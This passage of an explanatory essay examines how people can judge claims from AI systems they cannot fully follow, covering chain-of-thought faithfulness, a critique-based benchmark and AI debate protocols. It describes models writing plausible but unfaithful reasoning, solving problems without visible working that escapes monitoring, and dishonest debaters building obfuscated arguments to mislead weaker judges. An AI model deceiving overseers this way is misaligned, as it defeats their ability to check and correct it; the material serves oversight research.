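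Each grandmaster then attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
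| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The total gain was 11 puzzles, or an average of 0.85 per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

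The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The sample of four players is very small, and each player studied different concepts, so they can't be compared on the same material. The new puzzles may have been easier. No grandmaster studied ordinary positions for comparison, so the practice may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Time was also limited, and the researchers think the players might have learned more with more of it. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

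One puzzle shows how a reasonable objection can come from a missing step. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by moving a pawn to h6. A strong player could fairly object that White had reached the same square and given Black a free pawn move. But the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work for White several moves later. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. Someone who stopped calculating before the sacrifice would have no reason to withdraw the objection.

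After studying AlphaZero's calculations on similar puzzles, some of the best players in the world still chose a different move from AlphaZero's slightly more than half the time, even though the concepts had already passed a test of teachability. The players' successes also show only that they could apply a concept. The researchers couldn't fully put the concepts into words themselves, so they would have had no reliable answer key for a test that asked players to restate them.

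Other chess programs may be just as hard to learn from. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a program that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive its stronger play.

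### When the explanation is not the reason for the claim

Newton's answer to the dice problem was correct but his explanation was flawed, so someone who refuted the explanation would still have been wrong to reject the answer. The same can happen with an AI system, because its explanation may not be the reasoning that produced its claim. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the reasons that led to the claim, and merely *plausible* if it only sounds like such a report.

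Much of the evidence comes from the text that many AI models write while working on a problem, known as their chain of thought. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) discusses one explanation, that the model computes its answer first and then writes the reasoning to justify it.

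In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each written step in a model's reasoning mattered. They restarted the model many times from just before and just after a step, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. A similar remark about the position of point A led it to find a sign error, and raised the probability of the correct final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text were much less accurate at identifying the important steps than the measurements would have allowed. The study used small models working on mathematics, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest systems.

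Sometimes there is no written reasoning to examine. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. If a model like this later explains its answer, nobody can compare the explanation with a record of how it reached that answer.

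Some evidence is encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier finding that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, though that study tried only one kind of hint. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model's written reasoning more informative about what the model will do. The method helped monitors predict the model's behaviour on three benchmarks. But the explanation the engineer hears is a step further removed than the written reasoning, because the system composes it for her after the work is done.

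A valid proof establishes its theorem however its author came to believe it. But the explanation at the dam relies on simulations the engineer can't rerun, so she has to take it partly as a report of why the system recommends the rule. Suppose the logbooks show that she is right about the driftwood, and the gates take six days, not three. Then the explanation is wrong, but the rule may still be right, because the simulations may have used the true gate times while the explanation used a round figure from the manual.

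If an engineer exposes a mistake in the system's explanation of a rule, how much the board should worry about the rule depends on how often sound rules come with faulty explanations. If an engineer could expose a mistake in 30% of the system's explanations of sound rules and 60% of its explanations of flawed ones, then exposing a mistake doubles the odds that the rule is flawed, raising a 1% chance to about 2%.

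The board can also check whether the system's advice depends on the reason it gave. *Position* (2026) describes a test for AI models in which researchers change the factor that the reasoning called decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. At the dam, someone would enter a gate time of six days and run the system again. If it recommends a more cautious rule, the gate time mattered, and the board needs to know which figure the first run used. If it recommends the same rule, the explanation was probably unfaithful. The rule might be safe even with slow gates, or the system might be ignoring the gates altogether, which would be a more serious error than using the wrong gate time.

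### Beyond human understanding, or only too long?

All these tests assume that the engineer could follow the argument if the system explained it well enough. The philosopher Colin McGinn denies that this is always possible. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to understand that theory. No teacher could get a monkey to understand what an electron is, and human minds also evolved with limits. McGinn's main example is consciousness. McGinn argues that some property of the brain explains it, but that neither introspection, which shows us only consciousness, nor the senses, which show us only the brain, gives us the concept that would connect the two.

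The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any other being could. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a simple universal computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. On this view, a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with patience, paper and computers. Deutsch argues that calling something in nature forever inexplicable to us is no better than appealing to magic.

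Neither argument settles the matter. The monkey lacks language, and language may be what makes it possible to understand everything else. On the other side, a clerk could carry out every step of a program by hand without understanding what it does, so being able to run any program doesn't obviously mean being able to understand it. The Riemann proof fits Deutsch's view, because its obstacle is length and a computer has checked every step. The grandmasters' results fit both views, because the grandmasters learned some concepts in a short time and nobody knows whether they would have learned the others with more.

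The two views differ on the comprehension rate, c. If a sound claim is closed to the engineer, no explanation will make her understand it, so c is zero unless she gives in for some other reason. Her surviving objection then has a likelihood ratio of 1 − m, which cannot exceed 1, so it is no evidence against the claim however long the system keeps explaining. If Deutsch is right, c depends on how much time and teaching she gets. It may be very low after three rounds in one afternoon and high after a year of study, so an objection that survives the year deserves much more weight than one that survives the afternoon.

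A board that has to decide before the winter storms faces a low c on either view. It can still check whether her test scores improve with more teaching. If they do, the length of the explanation is at least part of the obstacle. If they don't, the concept may be beyond her or the system may be teaching it badly, and the scores won't show which. The board should be wary if the system says that its reasons are beyond any human, because it could say the same about a flawed rule and nobody present could prove it wrong.

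## Asking where the flaw is, and what to conclude when nobody can say

If the engineer passes the board's tests of understanding and still objects, the board should ask her where the argument fails. The best answer is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that reveals an error and that someone can check without following the rest of the argument. If the system claimed that the gates empty the flood space in three days, a logbook page showing that they took six would be a witness.

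### Why one error is easier to check than a whole argument

To certify an argument that needs all of its steps, you have to check every one, so the work grows with the argument's length. Refuting it takes only one bad step, and if someone has already pointed to that step, the length of the rest hardly matters. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, contrast certifying a fifty-page proof, which may be infeasible, with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before it.

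Finding the bad step can still be extremely hard, but the objector has to do that work, not the judge. In September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number online and wrote that it divides RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two secret primes that nobody had managed to factor before. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Lu gave almost no details of the method beyond a doubtful remark about pencil and paper. But nobody had to trust Lu, because anyone could check the claim by doing the division.

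A witness at the dam would work the same way. The board can read the logbook whether or not the engineer followed the simulations, and however persuasive the system is. The comprehension rate made her surviving objection nearly worthless as evidence when the gap was large, but that rate no longer matters here.

Some claims are hard to refute with a single case. One is the system's claim that the town will flood no more often under the new rule than under the old one. A simulated winter in which the town floods does not contradict this, because the town sometimes floods under the old rule too. The engineer would do better to challenge a step in the system's argument, for instance by finding a storm in the gauge records that could not occur in the simulation. Marro and colleagues call a field "witness-admitting" if wrong answers in it have errors that a judge can confirm from a short excerpt,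 such as a counterexample, a failed software test or a slip in algebra. They exclude matters of taste and claims that something exists when nobody has produced an example. For instance, one counterexample could not refute the claim that a safer rule must exist somewhere.

### A contest in which critics must name the error

Marro and colleagues built a contest on this idea to rank AI models on mathematics that may soon be too hard for people to grade. The contest has no answer key, so an answer counts as correct if no critic can produce a witness against it that a judge accepts within a fixed limit on effort. They call such an answer *critique-resilient*.

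A critic can claim *incorrectness*, *ill-posedness* or *obscurity*. Incorrectness means that the answer contains a specific error, which the critic must identify and demonstrate. Ill-posedness means that the question is defective, for example because it has two readings with different answers. Obscurity means that the answer omits or blurs something essential, so nobody could check it with reasonable effort. The critic must identify what is missing or unclear.

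The engineer at the dam could make all three claims. Her objection about the driftwood is a claim of incorrectness. If she cares about how deep the flood is while the system counts how often floods happen, she can claim ill-posedness, because "no more risk" has two readings and the rule may satisfy only one. If the system never explained how forecast errors on successive days are related, she can claim obscurity.

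The judge then rules the objection upheld, rejected or unresolved. "Unresolved" means the judge can't tell, and the contest discards those cases. Rejecting an objection doesn't show that the work is correct. In one of the researchers' examples, a critic calls a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case, so the judge must reject the objection even though the proof is wrong.

An answer is therefore guaranteed to be wrong if a careful judge upholds a witness of incorrectness, but it isn't guaranteed to be right if nobody produces one. These critics may have found no flaw within this budget, but better critics might still find one.

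This guarantee does not cover claims of obscurity, which mean only that someone could not follow or check the answer. The contest still counts an upheld obscurity claim as a loss for the model that answered. That rule makes sense if the aim is to get models to write answers others can check, but it means a model can lose with a correct answer. A reader with one afternoon could fairly call the 17-million-line Riemann proof obscure, even though a computer has checked every line. The board should therefore treat claims of obscurity separately from claims of error. When an obscurity claim is upheld, the board should ask the system to supply the missing step, but barely change its estimate of how likely the rule is to be flawed. If the system cannot supply the step, the board has more reason to suspect a flaw.

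In the experiment, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. Each question went to the other seven models, which gave 2,464 pairs of question and answerer. A question stayed in only if its author's own answer survived criticism from all the other models, which left 1,897 pairs. The models answered in 1,819 of these. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 of the answers and objected to 618.

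The critic and the answerer could then argue for up to five turns each before the remaining models voted. Unanimous votes were final, and people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided the rest. The models upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, and the other 44 went to the human judges. (These add up to 620, not 618, and Marro and colleagues do not explain the difference.) The final totals imply that models and people together upheld 593 of the 618 objections, or 96%.

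This success rate would not hold where flaws are rare, because about a third of the answers in the contest were bad, many of them from weak models. A better measure is how often the critics objected to good answers. If all 25 failed objections were aimed at good answers, and all 1,201 accepted answers were good, the critics objected to about 2% of the good answers and to every bad one. An objection with a specific target would then have a likelihood ratio of about 50 before anybody checks it, far above the 8 for the engineer's surviving objection when the gap was small. But if the chance of a flaw starts at 1%, a ratio of 50 raises it only to about 34%, so the board would still have to open the logbook.

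The true ratio is probably lower, because the critics missed some errors. Marro and colleagues had a stronger model compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it found contradictions between the two answers in 160 pairs, about 4%. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The contradiction rate was 14–18% in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. Two wrong answers can also agree, so the share of pairs with an error could be higher.

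The researchers also tested whether a judge can rule on errors in work it could not have done. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but the stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques. This is some evidence that checking is easier than solving, but if nearly all of those critiques were valid, as in the main contest, a judge that upheld every one would have scored about as well. In one published case, GPT-3.5 failed an easy check. An answer had called one measure of an operator's size by the name of another, the critic pointed this out, and the answerer admitted it. The other judges upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 sided with the answerer, reasoning that the admission had dealt with the criticism.

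Local checks also take time. The human judges spent about 90 hours ruling on 186 claims, including some from preliminary trials, or roughly half an hour per claim.

### Wrong arguments with no findable error

All of this assumes that a capable critic who knows an answer is wrong can say where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption often fails.

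The researchers were using people to test how debates between AI systems might go. Debaters who knew physics argued about problems such as how the water level changes when icebergs containing various objects melt. The researchers chose online workers as judges, selecting people who reasoned carefully but had gotten at least one easy physics question wrong. Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims, and each round went deeper into one disputed claim until the judge could decide it. A wrong answer has to rest on a wrong claim somewhere, so the researchers hoped the honest debater could trace the error to a claim that even this judge would see was wrong.

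Dishonest debaters found a way to prevent this. They supported a wrong answer with many reasonable claims, nearly all of them true. The honest debater knew that at least one was false, but not which one. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few steps are flawed and the argument is too long to search for them. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

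Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement F. The debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: A is true, and if A is true then F is true. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which. The debater then defends each claim with a further pair. To defend a claim X, the debater picks a new statement B, again as likely to be true as false, and claims that B implies X, and that if B does imply X, then X is true. If X is true, both new claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the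 second if B is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

The physics version is looser. The debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say and be substantial enough to help the case if the opponent doesn't challenge it. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or the opponent has left so many useful falsehoods unchallenged that the wrong answer is easy to support.

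The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment, but had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that they would work. Barnes also thought that someone used to mechanics might find such an argument fishy in that field, for instance because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but would not have that feeling about one in quantum physics. Debate researchers still treat the problem as serious. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names it as the main way debate could fail to reach the outcome that a full examination of the argument would give.

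### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number from the same list as RSA-260 but far larger, with 2,048 binary digits. Weis (2026) factored a number between the two in size with Claude's help, and *RSA-896* gives the factors. Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reported on November 30 that Germany's cybersecurity agency was looking into a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048. Publishing its two factors would settle the matter at once, but there was no public evidence that anyone had cracked it.

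In the example, two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 can be factored into smaller primes. It can, and the honest debater can show this without knowing the factors. A theorem of Fermat's implies that if N is prime, then any smaller positive whole number raised to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, so any other remainder means that N is not prime. A computer can calculate the remainder quickly even for enormous numbers. The honest debater runs a test of this general kind and adds a proof that the test is reliable. The proof first establishes a certain lemma, then shows that the lemma implies the test works.

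The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime, and argues that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. If both claims were true, the number would be prime.

Barnes and Christiano say the honest debater can't tell which step is false, which isn't quite right if the two steps cover every possible factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two different primes, one below its square root and one above, so for any X an opponent who knows this could name a false step. The dishonest debater can easily repair the argument by splitting only the range below the square root, because a number with no prime factor up to its square root must be prime. Exactly one step is then false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number, since each right answer halves the range and about a thousand in a row would leave only the factor.

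So the honest debater can say only that one of the two steps must be wrong, because the test shows that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater likewise replies that one of the steps in the proof that the test works must be wrong, and that finding out which is too hard. If the two sides keep splitting their arguments into smaller pieces, the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases.

| | Argument for the true conclusion | Argument for the false conclusion |
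|---|---|---|
| What the arguer says | The chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it | The chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it |
| What the opponent says | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
| A step the judge opens | Always correct | Almost always correct |

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* restates the false argument as a long list of intervals that supposedly contain no factor. At most two entries are wrong, and the opponent has to check every interval to find them. In the words of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent "can do no better than random guessing".

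Barnes and Christiano admit that this example wouldn't fool a good judge, because the proof about the test is short and the search for factors is hopelessly long. They think the physics arguments are harder to tell apart. Honest arguments also become long once a debater has to spell out every step for a layperson, so a judge can't pick out the dishonest ones by length. In two honest arguments that they partly wrote out, less than half of the structure already took about thirty claims. At the lowest level, the two sides sometimes differed only over whether a claim was nearly 100% certain or 96% certain, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Asking whether the argument matches the debater's real reasons doesn't help either, because an honest expert who reached the answer by a shortcut may have to build a different argument for the judge.

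### What random checks can find

If nobody can point to the flaw, the judge can still pick steps at random and check them. When a fraction f of the steps are flawed, the chance that k random checks find at least one flaw is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 20 at random. If one step is flawed, the judge finds it about 2% of the time. If 50 steps are flawed, the judge finds at least one about 64% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding a flaw, the judge would need to check about 45 steps if 50 are flawed, but 900, nearly the whole argument, if only one is.

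Twenty clean checks are therefore much stronger evidence that an argument is sound if a false argument would have had many flaws rather than one. A sound argument always passes all twenty. An argument with one flaw passes 98% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98 and the judge learns almost nothing from a pass. If a false argument would have had 50 flaws, the ratio is 0.36, and a judge who started at a 50% chance that the argument was false would end at about 26%.

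These figures hold only if the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly faults a good step 1% of the time, twenty checks of a sound argument will produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time. With one real flaw among the thousand steps, the chance of at least one reported fault rises only to about 20%. A fault reported in a random check is therefore almost no evidence that the argument is flawed until somebody has examined that step again.

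Checks work much better on arguments that would still hold if they contained a few mistakes. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI system that defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers in the field support it. Suppose it lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the real share is half or less, at least one sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on the list, must be listed falsely. Each random check of a listed paper then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false entry, and ten checks have about a 94% chance. Now suppose it lists 50 papers out of 99. A single false entry would overturn the majority, so the checker has to read all 50. Li and colleagues advise being very suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece rests on a rough human judgment.

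The drawback of that advice is that some true conclusions have only fragile arguments to support them. The debate procedure in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) rejects such arguments whether their conclusions are true or false, because it can't distinguish the two cases.

The several million simulated winters behind the system's case at the dam may all share one assumption about forecast errors. The case looks like the robust kind because a few faulty winters would make no difference to the average. But if the shared assumption is wrong, an engineer could inspect twenty winters, find every calculation correct and learn nothing about the mistake. She should check the assumptions that all the winters share first, and use random sampling for the rest.

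### What the objection is worth with and without a location

The board can now work out how much the engineer's objection is worth after she has looked for the flaw and not found it. Suppose, as before, that over her career she has objected to flawed proposals three times as often as to sound ones, so her objection began with a ratio of 3. The objection's survival after explanation adds almost nothing when the capability gap is large, but her failed search is new evidence. If the rule is sound, she was certain to find no real flaw. If it is flawed, she would have missed the flaw with probability 1 − d, where d is her chance of finding a flaw that exists. The ratio for a failed search is therefore 1 − d, which is never above 1.

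If a bad argument would have one flaw among 1,000 steps and she checks 20, her failure to find it has a likelihood ratio of 0.98. Multiplying by the ratio of 3 for her objection gives about 2.9, which raises a 1% chance of a flaw to 2.9%. If a bad argument would have 50 flaws, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.36, or about 1.1, which raises the chance only to 1.1%. It is therefore reasonable for her to say "I can't find it, but it's there" when nobody could be expected to find the flaw, but if it would have been easy to find, her failure cancels nearly all the evidence from her objection.

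The ratio of 3 comes from her record, and many objectors don't have one. A debater whose task is to oppose the argument will say that it has a flaw somewhere, whether or not it does. That objection starts with a ratio of 1, and an unsuccessful search for the flaw can only lower it. If the judge in the RSA-2048 debate hears the same complaint from both sides, they should keep the estimate they had before the debate unless other evidence favors one side.

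That debate has such evidence. The honest debater can't locate the flaw in the argument that RSA-2048 is prime, but has a strong reason to reject its conclusion, because the number fails a primality test. A judge who can run the test and trusts the mathematics behind it doesn't need to know which step of the argument failed. The engineer might be in a similar position. Suppose she runs the new rule on forty years of recorded storms and forecasts and finds that the town would have flooded four times, compared with once under the old rule. She still can't say which of the system's steps is wrong, but the board can repeat her calculation and should give it far more weight than a feeling that something is off. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because three extra floods in forty years could be bad luck.

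A counterexample to a step in the explanation has the opposite weakness. It can prove that the explanation fails without showing that the rule is unsafe, as with the gate times. For every objection that locates an error, the board should therefore ask whether the rule would still look safe with the error corrected.

### Knowledge that nobody can break into steps

Barnes and Christiano give a good argument against avoiding this difficulty by having a board ignore any belief whose holder can't lay out the reasons. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about many more things than they could prove to that standard in steps a layperson could check. An expert has concepts that make the argument short, and without them it may become unmanageably long. The expert may also trust those concepts because they have worked many times, not because they follow from anything simpler.

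As an example from AI, Barnes told Filan that a model may come to rely on a rule of thumb because the rule kept giving good results during training. To justify the rule in a debate, the model would have to report how well it did on all the training data. The model hasn't kept that information, and nobody could go through the data again for every dispute. Filan compared this with human conversation, where people sometimes justify advice just by saying that it has worked in the past.

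The same is true of both sides at the dam. The engineer has watched the reservoir for twenty-five years and can't list the observations that made her nervous. The system may also have learned patterns from forty years of readings that it can't break down into a sequence of small claims. The board would lose much of what both have learned if it accepted only what they could spell out, but accepting everything either side is confident about would leave it with no defence against an obfuscated argument.

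It can take a middle course, because a rule of thumb that nobody can justify step by step may still be testable as a whole. The engineer could look at descriptions of past winters, with the outcomes removed, and say which ones worry her. If she picks out the dangerous ones much more often than chance, her unease about the new rule is evidence of a flaw, but only if the new rule resembles the cases in the test. An instinct she formed under the old manual may be wrong when the reservoir is deliberately fuller in January.

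### Showing that an argument would be easy to fault

Barnes and Christiano suggest a partial solution based on the weakness in their own example. If the honest debater convinces the judge that a mistake in the primality proof would be easy to find, the opponent's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. Failing to find a mistake in the list of intervals would not be evidence that the list is honest, because nobody could be expected to find a factor of RSA-2048 whether or not it was.

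For the engineer's search, this means showing that d is high. If a skilled critic would find 90% of the flaws in arguments of this kind, a failed search has a ratio of 0.1 and reduces a 1% chance of a flaw to about 0.1%. The board could estimate d with planted errors like those in its tests of understanding. But even the author of an obfuscated argument can't see where its flaw is. If the board measures d on errors that are easier to find, it will trust failed searches too much.

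*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether a debater can know what it claims to know. Suppose the dishonest debater claims to know that a certain interval contains no factor of RSA-2048. The opponent can multiply two new primes and ask a fresh copy of the same debater which intervals contain a factor of the product. The opponent knows the answers because it chose the primes. If the copy confidently says that an interval contains no factor when it does, the debater has been claiming to know things it can't know.

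The proposal has gaps, most of which the post points out. The new question must look exactly like the ones in the dispute, or the debater will recognise the trap and answer truthfully that it doesn't know. For some problems, nobody knows how to write a suitable question together with its answer. The post's example comes from cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is very hard to reverse, so producing even one matching pair of puzzle and solution is intractable. In a comment on the post, Barnes raised a more hopeful possibility. An obfuscated argument has to spread its one error thinly over a great many steps. Prime factors make that easy, but it may be hard in other subjects, and people may be able to recognise those subjects.

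The board could try the same thing with a fresh copy of its system. It would describe another reservoir's rule, containing a mistake whose effects the board already knows, and ask the copy to vouch for each step of the argument for that rule. If the copy vouches for the flawed argument as firmly as the system vouched for its own, the board should stop citing the system's confidence as a reason to dismiss an engineer who can't say which step is wrong.

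## Breaking the dispute into steps a weaker judge can check

At the dam, one system explained its argument, and the engineer had to follow all of it or find the flaw herself. The board could instead have a second, equally capable system look for a flaw and lead her to it, or have her check parts of the argument that the first system doesn't choose. Computer scientists have proved what several such procedures can guarantee. How strongly a remaining objection suggests an error depends heavily on which procedure the board picks.

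### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

In a recursive debate, the two sides split a disputed claim into parts, pick one part, split that, and continue until they disagree about something a weak judge can settle. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can't count primes but can add, and can check whether a single number is prime.

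Alice must say how many of her primes lie in each half of the range. She says 15 are in the lower half, which is correct, and 11 are in the upper half, which has only 10. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits it, and he again points to the part with the wrong count. Two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total, so Bob can always find a wrong one. After at most seven splits, Alice is defending a single number, such as 91, as prime. Bob answers that 7 × 13 = 91, and the judge does the multiplication. For the primes up to a million, twenty splits are enough.

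The same method could work on the simulated winters. Suppose the system claims the town floods in 40,000 of four million winters, and a rival system reruns them all and gets a higher number. Halving the set 22 times narrows the dispute to one winter, which the engineer can work through herself.

Irving and colleagues proved how far this can go in principle. A judge working alone can settle only questions that need a short calculation. A judge who can also check a proposed answer can settle more, just as anyone could check Lu's factor of RSA-260. Each further turn of argument and reply extends the range again. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the range includes every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Finding perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one of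 them. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Bob needs it because he must know the right count for each half to point to the wrong one. With the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, counting the primes up to a hundred-digit number would take roughly 10^50 steps, more than any computer could finish. Alice can't do the count either, but she can invent a total and a count for each half. Bob may have good reason to think her total is wrong and still not know which half to choose, which makes hers an obfuscated argument.

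If both debaters were unlimited, Bob could reduce any correct objection to a claim the judge can settle, so the board could dismiss any objection he failed to reduce this way. A real debater can fail even when his objection is correct, because he may dispute the wrong half at some step. A win for Bob also doesn't prove that Alice's total was wrong, since she may have had the right total and made a mistake about one of the halves.

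### Writing out the whole argument

One way to help Bob is to make Alice write out every step at the start. In the procedure from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The procedure is called doubly efficient because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's. The honest side needs little more computing than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

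Bob can find an error here because a person could judge every step and, by the model's assumption, he can predict the verdict. His chance of finding a flaw that exists (d in the previous section) is therefore close to 1. If he still objects but can't name a step, his failed search is strong evidence that the argument is sound. If he names one and the judge agrees, the argument has failed, although a corrected version might reach the same conclusion.

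People often disagree about a step, so the main theorem covers judgments that vary from person to person. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction.

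The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it depends on how much small errors in Alice's predictions can change the conclusion. Even if the conclusion shifts no more than the predictions do, the published procedure's settings require about 20 million ratings of the disputed study. The theorem therefore shows that longer arguments needn't require more human judgment, but not that a real panel could supply the amount needed.

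A more basic limitation is that an argument broken into steps small enough for a human to check may be too long for any system to write out, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out. In the dam example, Alice would have to write out several million winters and defend every assumption behind them.

### Making the claimant find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes back to splitting claims but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

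1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how likely he thinks a yes is.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims, and everyone has agreed in advance on how the subclaims settle the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they go together, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
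4. Alice's bet pays off if Bob's new probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named. If they point the other way, she loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with Bob's probability for it.
6. When a subclaim is small enough, a person judges it, and that judgment settles the last bet.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. In the older kind of debate, Bob had to pick one subclaim, and he would find the flaw one time in ten. In the newer kind, he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice then has to show that he is wrong about one of them. If she picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that 90% is too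 high has the same average result. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is, so it no longer helps her to build an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

An honest Alice can still win. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, she follows the subclaims where his probabilities are furthest from the truth. He must either keep them low until a person's judgment contradicts him, or raise them and contradict himself. The bets grow each round, so she wins more when he is caught than she lost earlier.

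Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount rises steeply with the number of subclaims. One factor in the published bound is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice must split claims into very few parts. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers at every step, so in practice developers would have to hope that training produces him. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed an error in the 2025 preprint's definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

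An honest Alice's argument has to be stable. An argument is stable with constant ρ if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For the AI system that cited two thirds of the papers in its field, ρ is 4, however many papers there are. When a claim is true only if all of its subclaims are true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

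A high ρ lets a dishonest Bob cheat with little penalty. Suppose a true claim depends on every one of a thousand subclaims. Bob can say that exactly one is false, which makes the whole claim false, while giving each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice knows that they are all true, but whichever one she challenges, Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. Her bets therefore look almost the same as those of someone with an obfuscated argument, so the procedure excludes long chains of reasoning in which every step must be correct, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical steps to a proof checker such as Lean and debating only the rest.

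This procedure gives weight to Bob's objection even if nobody can locate the flaw. Alice's claim fails if she can't show that his doubts are misplaced, but the board shouldn't conclude that the claim is false. If the procedure rejected 95% of flawed rules and also 40% of sound ones, because only fragile arguments supported those, Bob's standing objection would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 and would raise a 1% chance of a flaw to 2.3%.

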